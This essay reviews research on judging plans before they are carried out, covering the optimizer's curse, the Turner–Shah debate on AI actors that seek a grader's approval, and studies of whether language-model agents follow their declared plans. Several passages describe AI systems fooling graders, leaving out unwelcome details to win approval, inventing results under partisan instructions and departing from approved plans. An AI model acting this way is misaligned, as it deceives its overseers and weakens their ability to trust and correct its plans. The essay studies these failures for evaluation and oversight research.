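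Real scores are noisier. Imagine a judge who reads each description, pictures one permitted execution at random, and scores that. Each score is right on average, since the pictured executions of D average −3 and those of E average 0.5. But when the judge picks the plan with the higher score, the following happens:

- Half the time the judge pictures one of D's two good executions, scores D at 8 on average, and picks it.
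- Otherwise it picks E, with an average score of 0.5.

The winning score averages 4.25. The real execution is independent of the one the judge pictured, so the chosen plan is actually worth −3 half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of −1.25. The judge therefore overrates the plan it picks by 5.5 points on average, even though it has no tendency to overrate either plan.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and a decision-maker's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54. A large overestimate is more likely when there are more options, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select it.

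Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any number of options. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate is zero on average, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

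The optimizer's curse shrinks when the options' true values differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the original simulation. When three options are worth −1, 0 and +1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. The curse also weakens when the options' errors are correlated. If a judge overrates every hospital plan by the same amount because it is too optimistic about hospitals, choosing among those plans doesn't add to that error, but the error remains.

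Smith and Winkler propose moving a high score towards what such plans are usually worth. Suppose the plans' true averages vary as much as those of D and E, with a variance of 3.06, and the judge's errors have a variance of 9. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a plan's value is only 3.06 / (3.06 + 9), or about a quarter, as far from the usual value as its score is. A plan that scores 5 points above the usual value is probably about 1.3 points above it. If the judge corrects every score this way and then picks the highest, the curse disappears. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities, and it is unclear where they would come from for new kinds of plan.

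The judge may still have made the best available choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the error to the naive estimate of the decision's outcome. But correcting the estimates can change which plan scores highest if some scores are noisier than others. The judge who pictured one execution per plan should discount its score for D far more than its score for E, because D's executions vary much more. It would be simpler for that judge to picture many executions of each plan and average the scores.

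### Filling the blanks with good intentions

Imagining more does not help a judge who always pictures the plan going well. This judge scores D at 10 and E at 2, and so picks D. If chance settles the choices left open in the plan, D gets −3 on average, 13 points below the judge's score. E's average would have been only 1.5 points below its score.

The charitable judge is in effect applying the angelic rule, which favours vague plans. The resulting error doesn't come from noise, and it doesn't average out over many plans. Smith and Winkler's figures give an idea of its size. Suppose a description permits ten executions, whose values are independent draws from a bell curve. The best will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If two plans have the same average, but the executions of one vary ten times as much, the judge will overrate that plan ten times as much and choose it.

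A charitable reading is appropriate for someone carrying out the plan, like the medical director. But a judge may also read the plan charitably without noticing, because a sensible way to carry it out is the first to come to mind.

### Leaving blanks on purpose

The omissions discussed so far have been accidental, but proposers who want approval can also choose what to leave out, without writing anything false.

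Suppose four hospital managers each plan to carry out D in a different way and can add a sentence saying how. The judge gives the bare text −3, the average of all four executions. The manager who will run extra clinics adds a sentence because it raises his score to 10, and the manager who will reorder the list by urgency adds one to get 6. The other two add nothing, since an honest sentence would lower their scores to −8 and −20. Now only these two managers submit the bare text, and their executions average −14. The score of −3 was accurate when managers wrote their descriptions without thinking about the judge, but it is too high once they choose what to disclose based on how the judge will score it.

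With this judge, a truthful proposer never has to accept a score below what its execution is worth, because it can always describe the execution in full. It leaves out details only when this raises the score, so every scoring error favours the proposer.

A judge who realizes that proposers are leaving out bad details can lower the score of the bare text to −14. The manager who planned to strike off patients who miss a call is then better off admitting it, and only the manager with the worst plan still says nothing. If everyone reasons this way, the judge can infer from silence that a plan is bad. But this works only if proposers know what will happen and which details the judge would care about. The town engineer who never thought about flushing the pipes would look just like one who was hiding something.

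A plan's description can omit details a judge would dislike even when nobody intends to hide them. If a program writes a thousand descriptions and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it will tend to keep one that leaves those details out. An AI system that learned to write plans from a judge's scores could learn to make the same omissions.

### Turner and Shah on evaluating plans

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a much more general argument against this arrangement in 2022. He considered designs with an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which scores them. Suppose that people want diamonds and build an actor whose goal is to find the plan that the grader rates as producing the most diamonds. Turner argued that if they succeed, the actor's goal is high ratings rather than diamonds. A plan that makes many diamonds may get a high rating, but so may a plan that fools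 the grader, and the actor's goal gives it no reason to prefer the one that makes diamonds.

He illustrated this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A child who cares about her evaluation gains by deceiving her. A child who cares about the work itself can still make mistakes, such as misjudging how distracting his friends will be, but he isn't looking for ways to be mistaken.

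Turner thought that making the grader wiser doesn't remove the problem. He explicitly included evaluations that nobody could physically tamper with, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give after thinking for a while, and even the verdict of a simulated extrapolated volition. Idealized approval of a plan belongs in the same group. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He expected little trouble with a small set of possible actions, but he thought that a set including every three-paragraph description in English would contain seriously deceptive entries, and that a clever actor would find them.

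Turner was objecting to a system that searches for high ratings as its goal. He wasn't objecting to people who think of a few plans, ask themselves how good each one seems, and choose the best, or to the use of ratings in training, where a rating changes how an AI system behaves without necessarily becoming the system's goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that the danger was real but not that it settled which design to use, because Turner had described how one design fails without asking how the other would. Shah argued that any promising approach takes information from people about what is good and uses it to select what the AI system does. If that process goes slightly wrong, strong selection will produce bad outcomes. A system that seeks high ratings will trick the grader, and a system that is supposed to have good values of its own will have values that are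 slightly off. In the second case, the mother might end up with a child who values difficult tasks, and so enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, someone training an AI system to value diamonds might reward it by mistake for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers without having an exactly correct definition of love, and the flaws rarely ruin anything. But a single plan that the grader badly overrates can ruin everything if the actor searches widely enough to find it. Shah doubted that the two cases were so different, because a flawed grader is good enough if the actor can't find the flaws, and a system with wrong values will pursue those values with all its ability. He imagined a system that values diamonds and discovers that it could save energy by letting in some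 impurities. To decide how many impurities a diamond may contain, it has to examine its own idea of a diamond, and its search for efficiency then exploits any weakness in that idea, much as an actor exploits weaknesses in a grader.

Another participant argued that a system built to seek ratings has both problems, because people must get the right values into the grader and also keep the actor from fooling it. Shah replied that the size of the errors matters more than their number, and that methods able to solve one problem would probably solve most of the other. That is possible, but he didn't show it, and the extra problem seems real whenever the proposer searches hard for a high score. Shah seems right that considering only two or three plans is no protection in itself, since it matters how someone came up with them.

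The two designs also differ in how the system makes the choices its plan description leaves open. A system built only to get the description approved has no incentive to make those choices well after approval, unless the judge will also rate the result. A system that shares the judge's aims will try to make them well, so a judge could rate its plans much closer to the best execution the description permits. If its values are slightly wrong, as Shah feared, it will make those choices slightly wrong too, and the approved description may look exactly the same as if its values were right.

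## Do judgments of a plan hold up once it is carried out?

The hospital plans and their execution gaps were imaginary. To measure a real gap, researchers need to score a plan before anyone carries it out, then score the result on a comparable scale. Few have tried, mainly because carrying out a plan takes so much more work than reading it. Research proposals are a convenient place to start because scientists already score both proposals and finished papers.

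### Forty-three research ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. The ideas were about natural language processing and came from an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Expert researchers wrote some of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, wrote the rest. Reviewers who didn't know the source judged the AI system's ideas more novel than the experts'.

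The plan descriptions were fairly detailed. One that Si and colleagues reprint includes a problem, a proposed method, a numbered list of experiments, sample inputs and outputs, and a fallback in case the method fails.

The 43 executors named topics they knew, and each received an idea at random from those topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the model. The executors had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the method, and had to report every change. They spent an average of 113 hours on an expert's idea and 94 hours on one of the model's. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of each idea. They used a form much like the one for the proposals, with scores from 1 to 10.

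| | Experts' ideas: before | After | Change | Model's ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, including effectiveness. On the later form, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the new method is mostly no better than existing ones.

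The experts' ideas also scored higher on every measure after they were carried out, but this reversal is much less certain than the fall in scores. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, the experts' lead was significant on every measure except novelty. When they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 projects, no difference was significant. The second comparison is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about which source produces better ideas.

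The first scores were nearly useless for choosing between individual ideas. The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts'. The strongest of the eight correlations was −0.32, for excitement about the model's ideas. In groups this small, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so exciting ideas may not really turn out worse. But there is no sign that the model's ideas that reviewers preferred did better once carried out.

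### Why the scores fell

The executors' choices could have spoiled the model's ideas. They reported an average of 2.9 changes to each expert idea and 3.1 to each model idea. Some changes filled in details the plan had left open, such as the exact wording of an instruction to a language model, while others departed from the plan. One of the model's ideas called for a dataset that does not exist, so it could not be carried out as written, and the executor dropped the experiment that needed it.

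Six of the model's ideas called for human ratings of the results, but the executors used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. This hurt at least one project, where a reviewer of the proposal had thought the analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution and a later reviewer complained that there was no manual evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the overall score of the remaining ones still fell by 2.01 points.

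That check covers only one kind of change. Each idea had a single executor, so we don't know how it would have turned out with a different one. Large but random differences between executors would weaken the correlations and leave the group averages about the same. Choices left open in the plans could explain the larger average fall for the model's ideas only if they turned out worse for those ideas than for the experts'. There is little evidence of this. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for the experts' and 6.42 for the model's) and gave their code the same average score, although the executors spent 19 fewer hours on the model's ideas. Si and colleagues also excluded one idea because it was so vague that the executor would have had to invent the method, so the study leaves out the clearest case of an open choice.

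*Regression to the mean*, the tendency for a lucky high score to be followed by a more ordinary one, could also make scores fall, as it does in the optimizer's curse. But Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than picking the best-rated ones, so lucky and unlucky first reviews should roughly cancel out within each group. The 24 ideas from the model could still have been a lucky draw, but they led the experts' ideas by 0.8 to 1.2 points before execution, and chance rarely produces a lead that large.

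Within each group, though, the correlations were so close to zero that the best forecast of an idea's final score was its group's average. A funder who had picked the five top-rated ideas would probably have been more disappointed than the table suggests.

The remaining explanations are wrong forecasts and a change in the standard. Some reviewers of the proposals said they scored them on the assumption that the experiments would work. One wrote that the paper would be solid if they did, but that there might be no paper otherwise. The executor does not control whether a method works, so a wrong assumption about it is a forecasting error, not a choice the plan left open. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that hardly any proposal reviewers had mentioned.

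Reviewers were probably also harsher on finished papers, since the experts' ideas lost 0.63 points overall while their other scores held steady. If this lowered the overall score of the model's ideas by the same amount, about 1.35 points of their drop still needs another explanation.

The novelty scores complicate this. The model's ideas lost a full point on novelty, even though a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Changes in novelty and in the overall score had a correlation of 0.81. The finished papers may have made it obvious how familiar the methods were, which would mean the first reviewers had misread the plans. Disappointing results could also have lowered every score, so that part of the fall doesn't reflect the plans themselves.

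Reviewers expected the model's methods to work better than they did, and this error, shared across its ideas, seems to explain most of the extra fall in their scores. It is hard to say how far this extends, because the ideas were all language-model prompting techniques that one person could test in three months, and the model that wrote them is now several generations old.

### Plans for people to follow

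A study can reveal more about execution if several people carry out each plan. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks that take minutes. Its interface, Planorama, shows a user a multi-step maths or trivia question and two plans written by a language model. The user picks the plan that looks more helpful, or calls it a tie, and then receives one of the two at random. The steps appear one at a time beside a calculator or a search engine, and the user has three minutes to answer. Across 300 questions, 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

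Some users are better at trivia than others, so Balepur and colleagues could not simply average the results for each plan. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))).

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A user whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A similar equation models speed. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β helped users more.

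The next table gives the percentage of questions on which each way of choosing picked the plan that helped more. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time on average.

| | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, reading both plans | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o agent, carrying out both plans | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Six reward models | 51.3 to 60.0 | 50.7 to 53.3 |

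*Reward models* are trained to score answers, usually on examples of what people prefer, and developers use them to train other models. These six agreed with users' preferences 53% to 67% of the time, and were generally worse at predicting what would help. An agent that had tried the plans out got the highest figure in the table. In maths, trying the plans out gave no advantage over reading them.

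Users were no better at choosing for themselves. They answered about as accurately and quickly with a plan they had rejected as with one they had picked. This is a problem for the hope that idealized approval is close to what people already prefer, since these users fully shared the goal and still could not tell which plan would help them reach it.

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked which country the Auckland Aces' sport comes from. Most users preferred the plan that looked this up in a single search, but that search led one user who followed it to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the lookup into two smaller searches and worked every time. Readers can't tell from the text of either plan how the search engine will respond.

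Another question was about the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton. One plan included a step to find his "biggest box office hit", and five users typed that phrase into the search engine, which led them to *John Carter*, a famous flop. The plan didn't specify a search query, but its wording made a bad one likely.

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts at the least helpful plans. Most of the errors, by both people and the GPT-4o agent, came from carrying out a correct step badly, so a judge who checked every step of the plan would have missed those errors.

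Poor judgment also contributed. Users liked short plans, and simple features such as length and wording shared with the question explained 12% to 14% of the variation in their preferences, but almost none of the variation in how much the plans helped.

Even a perfect judge would probably have gotten some pairs wrong, because each plan had only about seven executions, and luck often decided which of two nearly equal plans counted as more helpful. Balepur and colleagues point out that the better plan in each pair had clearly better results. But they used those same results to decide which plan was better, and sorting this way produces a difference even between two identical plans. The scores in the table are therefore probably slightly too low, though noise is unlikely to explain all of the judges' failures.

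### One brief, many analysts

Planorama's users followed simple steps. Skilled people who work on a task for months have far more choices to make, and several large projects have measured how much their results differ when everyone starts from the same brief. Any differences therefore arise after a judge would have approved the brief.

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

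Peer ratings of the analyses' quality didn't explain the differences either, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019). A judge therefore could not have fixed the problem by insisting on good analysts.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a larger project with brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that 70 teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was active. The results varied across these teams too, according to *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages*.

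Some of the choices behind this variation are worse than others. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the variation to three pitfalls and suggest ways to avoid them. This makes little difference to someone who approved only the brief, because the brief permitted both the good and the bad analyses.

AI agents make such experiments much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used agents built on four language models to run 4,946 analyses of the soccer data, a trial of AI coding assistants, and American survey data about television news. Each brief specified the exact quantity to estimate, which avoids the problem Engzell raised about the immigration study by Breznau and colleagues, that its teams had been testing different hypotheses. A second AI system read the full record of every run and rejected a third of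 the runs for faults such as invented results. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on the television question they differed even in the direction of the effect.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to the results, but telling it to search for whatever analysis best supported the hypothesis made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most partisan instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The auditing system rejected more than half of the runs with partisan instructions and between a fifth and a quarter of the others, which narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

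In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that agents given different personas drew opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with their assigned beliefs. Reading the final report was often not enough to catch this, as 86% of the reports passed a review by AI and 78% passed a review by a majority of human experts. Someone judging the original brief has much less to go on than these reviewers had.

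An ordinary choice of measure can change the result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents studied how trading on a stock exchange had changed. Those that measured volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. Researchers use both measures. Some choices depended heavily on which model the agents ran on. To test how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents on one model measured autocorrelation, which is how strongly price changes correlate with earlier ones, while every agent on the other used a test called the variance ratio. The brief didn't specify a test, but a judge who knew which model would carry it out could have predicted the choice.

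These studies measure how much results vary for one description, but calculating the visible share also requires the differences between descriptions. Si and colleagues compare many descriptions but have only one execution of each, so their study can't give the visible share either. Planorama's data has both kinds of variation, but Balepur and colleagues did not calculate the share.

### Forecasting results from descriptions

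Language models have done much better than this at predicting some results from text. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had models read about two AI methods and predict which would score better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores.

Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods from older papers and let it search the earlier literature. It picked the better-performing method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

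If scores and results both followed bell curves, picking the winner 77% of the time would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75. The visible share can't be lower than the squared correlation, so for those texts it would be at least 0.56. The conversion is rough, but it makes the claim that descriptions reveal almost nothing look too strong.

Experts found the task very hard. On 45 pairs from language processing, the majority vote of five researchers was right 22 times and the trained model 29 times. Without the special training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored around 50% or lower, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That may be a bit harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

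The texts had a large advantage over a plan awaiting approval because they were written after the work was done. A language model had summarized each method from a finished paper, with instructions to leave out the results, so the summary could include choices the researchers had settled along the way. Wen and colleagues also dropped ties and required at least three benchmarks per pair, which removes some of the luck in the comparisons.

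They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. It chose correctly between a new method and an existing one in 21 of 33 cases, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The summaries used in this test also came from papers that the executors wrote after finishing the work, so the result doesn't show that the system could have chosen as well from the original proposals.

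All of this evidence concerns methods in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, where benchmarks determine which method is better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that specially trained small models can match or beat leading ones at a similar task, but only in language processing. Wen and colleagues also mention earlier work in neuroscience, in which models had to tell a study's real abstract from a copy with altered results. They consider that task easy. None of these forecasts required judging how good the outcome would be for anyone.

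Experience with the setting where a plan will be carried out seems to improve judgments of the plan more than a more capable judge does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions about changes to how AI models are trained or used, using more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. When the predicting model received lessons from experiments already carried out in the same setting, the correlation between its ranking of new changes and their actual ranking rose by 0.27. Adding these lessons could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

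## Do AI agents carry out the plans they state?

The people in these studies mostly tried to follow the text they received. It is less clear that an AI agent will follow a text, even one it wrote itself. Many agents begin a task by stating a plan, and a judge who approves that plan relies on the agent to carry it out.

### Keeping the steps in order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using agents built on three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified requires fixing bugs in real software. The agent first wrote a plan, then passed it to a generic executor running on the same model. The executor runs a loop in which the model reads the result of its last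 action, reasons about it and picks the next one. The plan is part of the text the model reads, but nothing in the program forces the model to follow it.

A program with fixed rules then compared each plan with the record of actions. A run passed if every step the program could check appeared in the planned order, even if the agent took extra actions between steps. For example, one ALFWorld plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, which the rule allows.

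Longer plans give an agent more chances to deviate. If it followed each step with the same probability r, independently of the other steps, it would follow a whole plan of n steps with probability rⁿ. Under this assumption, the pass rate for plans of four or five steps gives an estimate of r, which can be used to predict the pass rate for longer plans. The table below compares these predictions with the actual pass rates. The second column gives the lowest and highest values among the three models, and the other columns give averages over the models, all in percent.

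| | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | Predicted | 8–10 steps | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 41 | 12 | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 32 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 65 | 53 | 53 | 39 | 42 |

The predictions use a separate r for each model and take 4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps as typical lengths. On the two website benchmarks, longer plans did about as well as a constant r predicts. The same is true of SWE-bench plans of up to seven steps, and the 11% for its longest plans depends heavily on DeepSeek, whose result varied widely between repeated runs. These three benchmarks therefore provide no evidence that agents follow each step less reliably just because a plan is long. Even a constant rate of slips is enough to make most long plans fail. An agent with a 95% chance of following each step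 would complete a twenty-step plan without a slip only 36% of the time.

This check is a bit lenient. If some plans are easier to keep than others, long plans should be kept more often than predicted, so a result that matches the prediction could hide some real worsening.

On ALFWorld, Gemma followed half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, far below the 36% that a constant r predicts. Something other than length may explain the drop. Gemma's longer plans tended to be hierarchical, with goals divided into subgoals, and it followed fewer than 1% of its hierarchical plans. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, and searching drawers for an object quickly uses these up.

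The paper's abstract gives a pass rate of 22–45% on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but this range leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues don't explain the omission. At least four appendix tables lack the same runs, so they may have finished late. The discussion of WebArena also gives pass rates of 66–69% and plans of fewer than four steps, but the detailed results show pass rates of 42–68% and averages of five to seven steps.

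All these percentages are rough because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two human raters judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, giving a *kappa* of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each rater about as well as the raters agreed with each other. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one might follow its plans more closely.

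### Executors that enforce a plan

Oota and colleagues also built executors that make the plan part of the program. One gives the model the steps of a fixed plan one at a time, and another lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. A third divides the task into subgoals for separate workers, and a fourth carries out several alternative plans and picks the result that looks best. The agent declares which kind of plan the task needs, and the program sends the task to the matching executor.

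According to the abstract, enforcing plans this way raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. Both gains are for DeepSeek and come from using the single best executor on every task, which the researchers could identify only from the results on those same tasks. When the agent's own declaration determined the executor, success was 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the DeepSeek agent did no better this way than with the generic executor (46% against 47%).

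Extra attempts explain part of the 92%, since the best executor on ALFWorld tried three or four plans per task. But when Oota and colleagues gave an agent without a plan three attempts and had the same judge pick the best result, it succeeded only 53% of the time, so enforcing the plans does seem to have helped on ALFWorld.

It is harder to say whether the agents kept to their plans. Oota and colleagues did not run the order check on the enforced runs, because the program issues the steps in order and they treat this as settling the question by design. Issuing the steps in order shows that the program issued step 3 after step 2, but not that the model carried out step 3 or even reached it. On SWE-bench, agents with a fixed plan finished all their steps in about 1% of runs, yet they repaired 30% to 37% of the bugs.

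The executor that could revise its plan finished every step in 100% of runs on ALFWorld, probably because, under the scoring instructions, each run is compared with the latest revision of the plan. Someone who had approved the first version would learn very little from this score about whether the executor followed it.

A language model judge scored each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 after seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The correlation between a plan's score and its success was never stronger than 0.18. Most plans scored well, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, the plans that DeepSeek wrote for the generic executor averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while those it wrote for the executor with rival plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Much of the difference in success came from what the executor did with the plan, which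 the judge could not tell from the text.

### Eight versions of one plan

Those agents wrote their own plans, whereas *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose designers gave them one. SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, includes a plan in its standing instructions. The study analysed 21,120 runs with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has four phases, in which the agent should *navigate* the code to find the relevant part, *reproduce* the bug with a new test that fails, *patch* the code, and *validate* the patch with further tests.

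They measured compliance in three ways:

- *Phase compliance* is the fraction of planned phases that occur at least once.
- *Order compliance* looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that start in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- *Phase fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed. It falls when the agent does things that are not in the plan.

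The overall score is the cube root of the product of phase compliance, order compliance and phase fidelity. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent started by writing tests to reproduce the bug, then began navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. All four phases occurred, so phase compliance is 1. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so in the planned order the phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list has three of the four numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, phase fidelity is 1 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, even though the agent didn't fix the bug.

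In another run, the agent went straight from navigating to patching, then submitted its work without testing it. The run scored 0.5 for phases and 0.5 for order, but 0.63 overall. An average score of 0.75 is therefore weaker evidence that agents follow their plans than it may seem.

Phases are at least easy to recognise. When two people labelled 320 actions by phase, their labels and the program's agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). The two studies asked raters different questions, but it is surely easier to tell whether an agent edited the code than whether a dozen actions add up to the fourth step of a plan. A coarse plan commits the agent to little, which makes it easier to check afterwards.

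The four models followed the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also did a lot that wasn't in the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

All four models fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. But Devstral-small still went through mostly the same four phases, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them. Both models had evidently learned this way of working in training, and much of their apparent compliance would therefore have happened without a plan.

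A plan that asks for something unusual is a better test of whether an agent follows instructions. One version told the agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small performed nearly all the phases, but its average score for order was about 0.75 or less, and a run that keeps the old order scores 0.75. A person who approved the new plan would therefore mostly have gotten the old order. Ignoring the new order probably did no harm in this case, since reproducing a bug first helps to locate it.

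Another version of the plan added a phase at the start and another at the end for running the project's existing tests. With this version, DeepSeek-V3 performed fewer than 60% of the planned phases and fixed fewer bugs. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which often ran these tests anyway, did only slightly worse. Adding a written summary at the end made little difference to any of the three. Leaving out a single phase tended to hurt results more than removing the whole plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because it repeatedly sent malformed commands, in 349 runs when the plan left out reproducing the bug and in 413 when the plan added a summary.

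Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence during a run as the model's context fills with file contents and error messages. When they repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders must have helped the other three in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure, perhaps by keeping the agent from exploring irrelevant files.

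On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance fell by 13% on average. Many runs went back and forth between reading and editing code and never reached validation. This result comes from only 31 tasks, because Liu and colleagues kept just those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan.

### When a departure matters

An agent may be right to depart from its plan. After excluding bugs whose outcome changed from run to run, Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only when it had no plan. On one of these bugs, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and got the patch right, though it may have remembered the answer from training. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither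 necessary nor always beneficial.

Across whole runs, the link between compliance and success varied by model. Compliance was higher in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. There was no clear difference for DeepSeek-V3, and for GPT-5 mini compliance was slightly higher in unsuccessful runs, probably because it followed the plan most closely on the hardest bugs.

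Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, sorted the errors that experts had found in the records of a research agent answering GAIA questions. Of the 281 errors in the half they kept for testing, 65 involved a failure to follow the plan and 14 involved a poor plan, though an error could fall into more than one category. The experts had rated 52 of the 65 as high-impact, but only 3 of the 14. A judge who found every flaw in this agent's plans would therefore have prevented few of the serious errors.

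But the experts were looking for errors, so they would not have listed a harmless departure from the plan. Serious errors on their list often involved a departure, but that doesn't mean departures are usually serious.

Whether a departure matters depends on why the step was in the plan. If the town's pipe crew starts at the opposite end of the eastern district from the one the plan names, it departs from the plan's text without changing anything the council cares about. The crew that stops at the garden wall leaves in the ground lead that the council voted to remove. In the earlier notation, V(p) − V(e) is close to zero for the first crew and large for the second. The difference can be negative when the executor finds something better than the judge pictured.

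Most steps in a plan are means to an end, and the judge is usually better off if the agent finds better means. A limit such as "ask before deleting anything" is different, because the judge may have accepted the rest of the plan only on that condition. With scores like the ones above, skipping a phase lowers the score by the same amount whether the phase was a convenience or the reason somebody agreed to the plan.

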